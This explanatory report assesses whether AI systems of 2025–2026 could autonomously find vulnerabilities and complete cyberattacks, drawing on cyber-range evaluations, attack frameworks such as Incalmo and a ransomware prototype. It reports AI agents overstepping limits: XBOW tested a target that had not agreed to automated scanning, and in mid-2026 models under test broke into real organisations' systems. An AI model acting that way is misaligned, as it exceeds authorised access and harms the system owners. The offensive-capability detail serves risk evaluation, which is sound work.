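XBOW did not always have clear permission to test. One bug bounty programme removed the company because its rules didn't allow automatic scanners. XBOW called this a hiccup and reported no break-in. The case shows how an agent that works across thousands of targets can end up testing someone who never agreed to it, which would matter under the World Economic Forum's ban on any unauthorised access.

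The better argument for counting these cases is that the Beijing wording concerns what a system is "able to" do. An attacker with the same system could find the same flaws and not report them. OpenAI's High threshold partly reflects this concern, because a model can reach it just by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. XBOW arguably did this for common web flaws, since proving such a flaw often means exploiting it. Big Sleep's first find was further from the threshold because the agent produced a crash, not a working exploit.

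Attackers have since begun to use the same skill. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A criminal group planned to use it on a large scale to bypass two-factor authentication in a system administration tool. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group's own errors probably interfered with the plan, and the vendor issued a patch after Google alerted it. The code contained a made-up severity score, which was one clue that AI had helped.

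By November, Google was describing an AI framework that turned security patches into exploits without human involvement (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) linked the framework to real attacks. These cases make it hard to treat vulnerability discovery as purely defensive, but they don't show that the systems of 2025 could have done the same.

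The main reply is that discovery is only one stage of an attack, and not always a necessary one. An AI system could be excellent at finding bugs and still be poor at carrying out attacks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that much real-world harm comes from vulnerabilities that are already public but that many users haven't patched, so a system could also be a dangerous attacker without ever finding a new bug.

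There is good evidence that exploiting a flaw after finding it was hard. Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6, a stronger model than those of 2025, several hundred attempts to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. This makes it unlikely that Big Sleep in 2025 was as good at exploiting flaws in well-defended software as it was at finding them. The result is weaker evidence about XBOW, because common web flaws are often much easier to exploit than browser flaws.

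That gap soon narrowed. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it initially offered only to selected partners and open-source developers. When the researchers repeated the Firefox experiment with this model, it produced 181 working exploits. It could also find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser when a user told it to. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that could let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that led to this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total.

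The scale of discovery has changed even more. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. Anthropic's separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating.

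Finding the flaws had become easier than fixing them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities to open-source developers, who had patched 75. Most were still within the usual 90-day window for a fix, but some developers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

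## Whether AI models could complete an attack alone in controlled tests

None of the three cases from 2025 shows whether a model could have completed an attack without help. Researchers can test this by leaving an agent alone in a simulated network. The results are directly relevant to the Beijing wording because it concerns ability.

### How a cyber range works and how it can mislead

To build a cyber range, researchers connect virtual machines into a network and leave flaws in some of them. They give the agent an objective and divide the route to it into steps, so they can measure how far the agent gets even if it never finishes.

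The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones. The range has 32 steps, from surveying a company's network to taking it over completely, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

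The test is easier than a real attack in some ways. The agent starts with access to the network. There are no defenders or defensive software, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The testers also planted a route to the objective. A real network may not have one, or its owner may notice the intruder halfway and lock them out.

A range can also understate what a model can do. Tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, cost money, so testers limit how many an agent can use. The limit on The Last Ones was usually 100 million per run. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A poor framework can also hold a model back. A well-funded attacker might therefore get more out of a model that failed on a range, though success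 on a range is still weak evidence that a model could attack a well-defended company.

### What the models of 2025 could do

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps and finished none of its 15 runs. No model from before 2026 finished a run. The table combines the Institute's results with those collected by Anterola and colleagues.

| Model | Release | Average steps (of 32) | Runs finished |
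|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Opus 4.5 finished none of its 15 runs, but this doesn't establish that it couldn't finish one. According to the Institute, only five of the runs went up to 100 million tokens, while the others stopped at 10 million. A model with a one in five chance of finishing each run would still fail all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The average number of steps is better evidence, because the models that finished some of their runs averaged 22, twice as many as Opus 4.5.

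The Institute's tests of shorter tasks support the same conclusion. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, another 2025 model, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The Institute said that its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and its simple framework understated what models could do, but 16 minutes is still far less than 20 hours.

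Shanghai AI Laboratory ran a different test with a similar result. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in increasingly realistic environments. Seventeen had a single vulnerable machine. Seven had several machines, often including harmless ones, so the agent had to work out which to attack. In another five, the agent had to break into one machine to reach the next. Each model had five attempts at each environment, with at most 80 actions per attempt on the single machines and 150 on the others.

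| Model | Single machine | Several machines | Chained machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.133 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.067 |

The maximum score in each column is 1. Solving one of the five chained environments should earn 0.2, so the scores in the last column presumably include credit for partial progress. No model scored higher than Claude on the chained environments.

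In the hardest environment, the agent had to use three vulnerabilities across two connected networks, and every model failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro broke into the first machine but could not move on to the next. The agents often failed to use what they had learned from the first break-in, or lost track of the overall objective. Claude had moved between machines in the espionage campaign, but with a purpose-built framework and human approvals.

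The Shanghai result is only moderately strong evidence about the models themselves, because 150 actions is a tight limit for a long attack and every model used the same open-source framework, CAI. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) had already tested CAI with Claude Sonnet 4 on ten networks of many machines, and it captured no important targets. When they gave the same model a better framework, the results were very different.

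### What a human-built framework adds

Singer and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built Incalmo, a framework to automate red-teaming, in which an organisation has its own network attacked to find weaknesses. They tested it with ten models on the ten networks. With the models' results combined, Incalmo captured every critical asset (a key machine or set of data) on five networks and some of the assets on four more.

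In a larger test, Incalmo with Claude Sonnet 4 captured at least one critical asset on 37 of 40 networks, each with 22 to 50 machines. It succeeded in all five attempts on 28 of them. Across all five attempts combined, it captured every critical asset on only nine networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. The same model succeeded on three networks with the best of the other frameworks.

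No human stepped in during these attacks, but they relied heavily on software the researchers had written beforehand. The model mainly planned the attack, choosing from five kinds of task, such as scanning the network or moving to another machine, and ordinary code carried out each one. Other software kept track of the network and could recommend a next move. When the researchers removed the five ready-made tasks, none of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out every task as well as plan, it failed on all three networks they tried. The networks contained only publicly known types of weakness, and nobody defended them.

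*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues at New York University, 2025) describes a prototype attack that comes closer to the financial harm in the Beijing wording. Ransomware is malicious software that locks, steals or destroys files so that criminals can demand money. In this prototype, a language model wrote the malicious code during the attack and adapted it to the victim's computer. The researchers tested two publicly downloadable models on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, with ten different sets of files for each.

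The models surveyed the computer, picked out sensitive files, chose what to do with them and wrote a ransom note. On average, the two models found 63% and 69% of the sensitive files. Encryption worked in 85% of runs and destruction in 95%. Copying files out of the personal computer was less reliable, succeeding 70% of the time for the larger model and 50% for the smaller one. The larger model often refused to read the contents of sensitive files, but the smaller one usually complied, even though the researchers used no special techniques to get around safety training.

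No human approved anything once the program started, so the prototype meets even a strict definition of "autonomously" for the part of the attack that it covered. That part was fairly small, because the researchers assumed that the program was already running on the victim's computer and excluded lateral movement, gaining wider permissions and evading security software. They also fixed the four phases in advance, wrote the instructions for each task and supplied three types of harmful action to choose from. Ordinary ransomware also encrypts files without an operator, and WannaCry spread from computer to computer by itself in 2017. The model added the ability to judge which files mattered and to tailor the attack to them.

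### Does the framework count as part of the AI system?

If the framework doesn't count, neither study shows much about the red line, but a model's ability is hard to measure without a framework. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers planted nine flaws in a piece of software, and a very small model found all nine using a framework they had built around it. Without the framework's handcrafted parts, the model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, and only two on a looser measure. The researchers conclude that offensive capability belongs to the model, the framework and the testing method together.

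This supports a broad reading of "AI system", but a very broad reading makes the red line almost meaningless. It would count a conventional hacking tool with a language model attached as an AI system, even if human-written code did nearly everything. One way to check whether the model matters is to remove it and see whether the rest still works. Singer and colleagues came close to this by testing Caldera, a conventional attack tool with more than 1,000 possible actions, which was largely unable to attack the same networks. That suggests the model's planning mattered, though they did not report a test in which a simple program, instead of a model, chose among Incalmo's tasks.

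It still seems more reasonable to count the framework, since an attacker would use the whole system. If it counts, Incalmo is the best evidence that a 2025 AI system could carry out an attack alone, at least against an undefended network with known weaknesses. Counting the framework also makes the developers' burden of proof much heavier, because a company may find that its model can't complete an attack, and someone else may then write a framework that lets it. Riegler and colleagues would therefore make testing the duty of whoever controls the whole system and can foresee what it will do.

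### A scale with three steps

Anterola and colleagues proposed replacing a single cyber threshold with three:

1. assisted operation across several stages of an attack
2. autonomous discovery of vulnerabilities
3. autonomous end-to-end intrusion against hardened targets.

A model reaches the lowest step if it can finish The Last Ones at all, using a fixed test set-up and no more than 100 million tokens. Counting any ability to finish was meant to avoid arguments over whether the pass mark should be, say, 5% or 10%. So that one lucky run isn't enough to pass, the lower end of the confidence interval (the range of success rates consistent with the results) must be above zero. Two successes in ten runs meet this requirement, with an interval of about 3% to 56%.

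Requiring the lower end of the interval to be above zero doesn't prevent a single lucky run from putting a model on the scale. With the type of interval used, the lower end is above zero after even one success. For one success in ten runs, it is about 0.25%. Fixing the number of runs in advance helps more, because testers then can't keep running the model until it succeeds, or stop before it does.

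The systems of 2025 do not fit the scale neatly. The espionage campaign matches the name of the lowest step almost exactly, but no 2025 model could pass that step's test, which allows no human help. Anterola and colleagues judged that AI systems had already reached the second step for open-source software, citing one that had found 203 confirmed zero-days. Big Sleep arguably reached that step in 2025, though it had reported far fewer flaws. A system can therefore reach the second step without the first, and Anterola and colleagues track the two abilities separately. No published test showed a 2025 system reaching the third step.

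### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the Institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial systems, in 3 of 10. The Institute counted three completions of The Last Ones by GPT-5.5, but Anterola and colleagues list two.

After the first of these tests, the Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. The Institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. If a heavy loss to a small firm counts as "serious", that conclusion already puts the model close to crossing the Beijing line.

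On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way through. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

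The Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

The Institute said the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The lack of defenders is a reason for some caution, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed under similar conditions. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged only 59% on a test of complete attacks, though this was up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate test with real software and hardware, it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category.

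In July 2026, AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports such incidents that summer involving models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

The later results make the 2025 failures more informative because they show that a model could finish The Last Ones within the same token limit. Mythos Preview, which succeeded, arrived about five months after Opus 4.5, which had failed. In February, the Institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The Institute's published results for 2025 cover only released models, but the Beijing red line also applies to unreleased ones.
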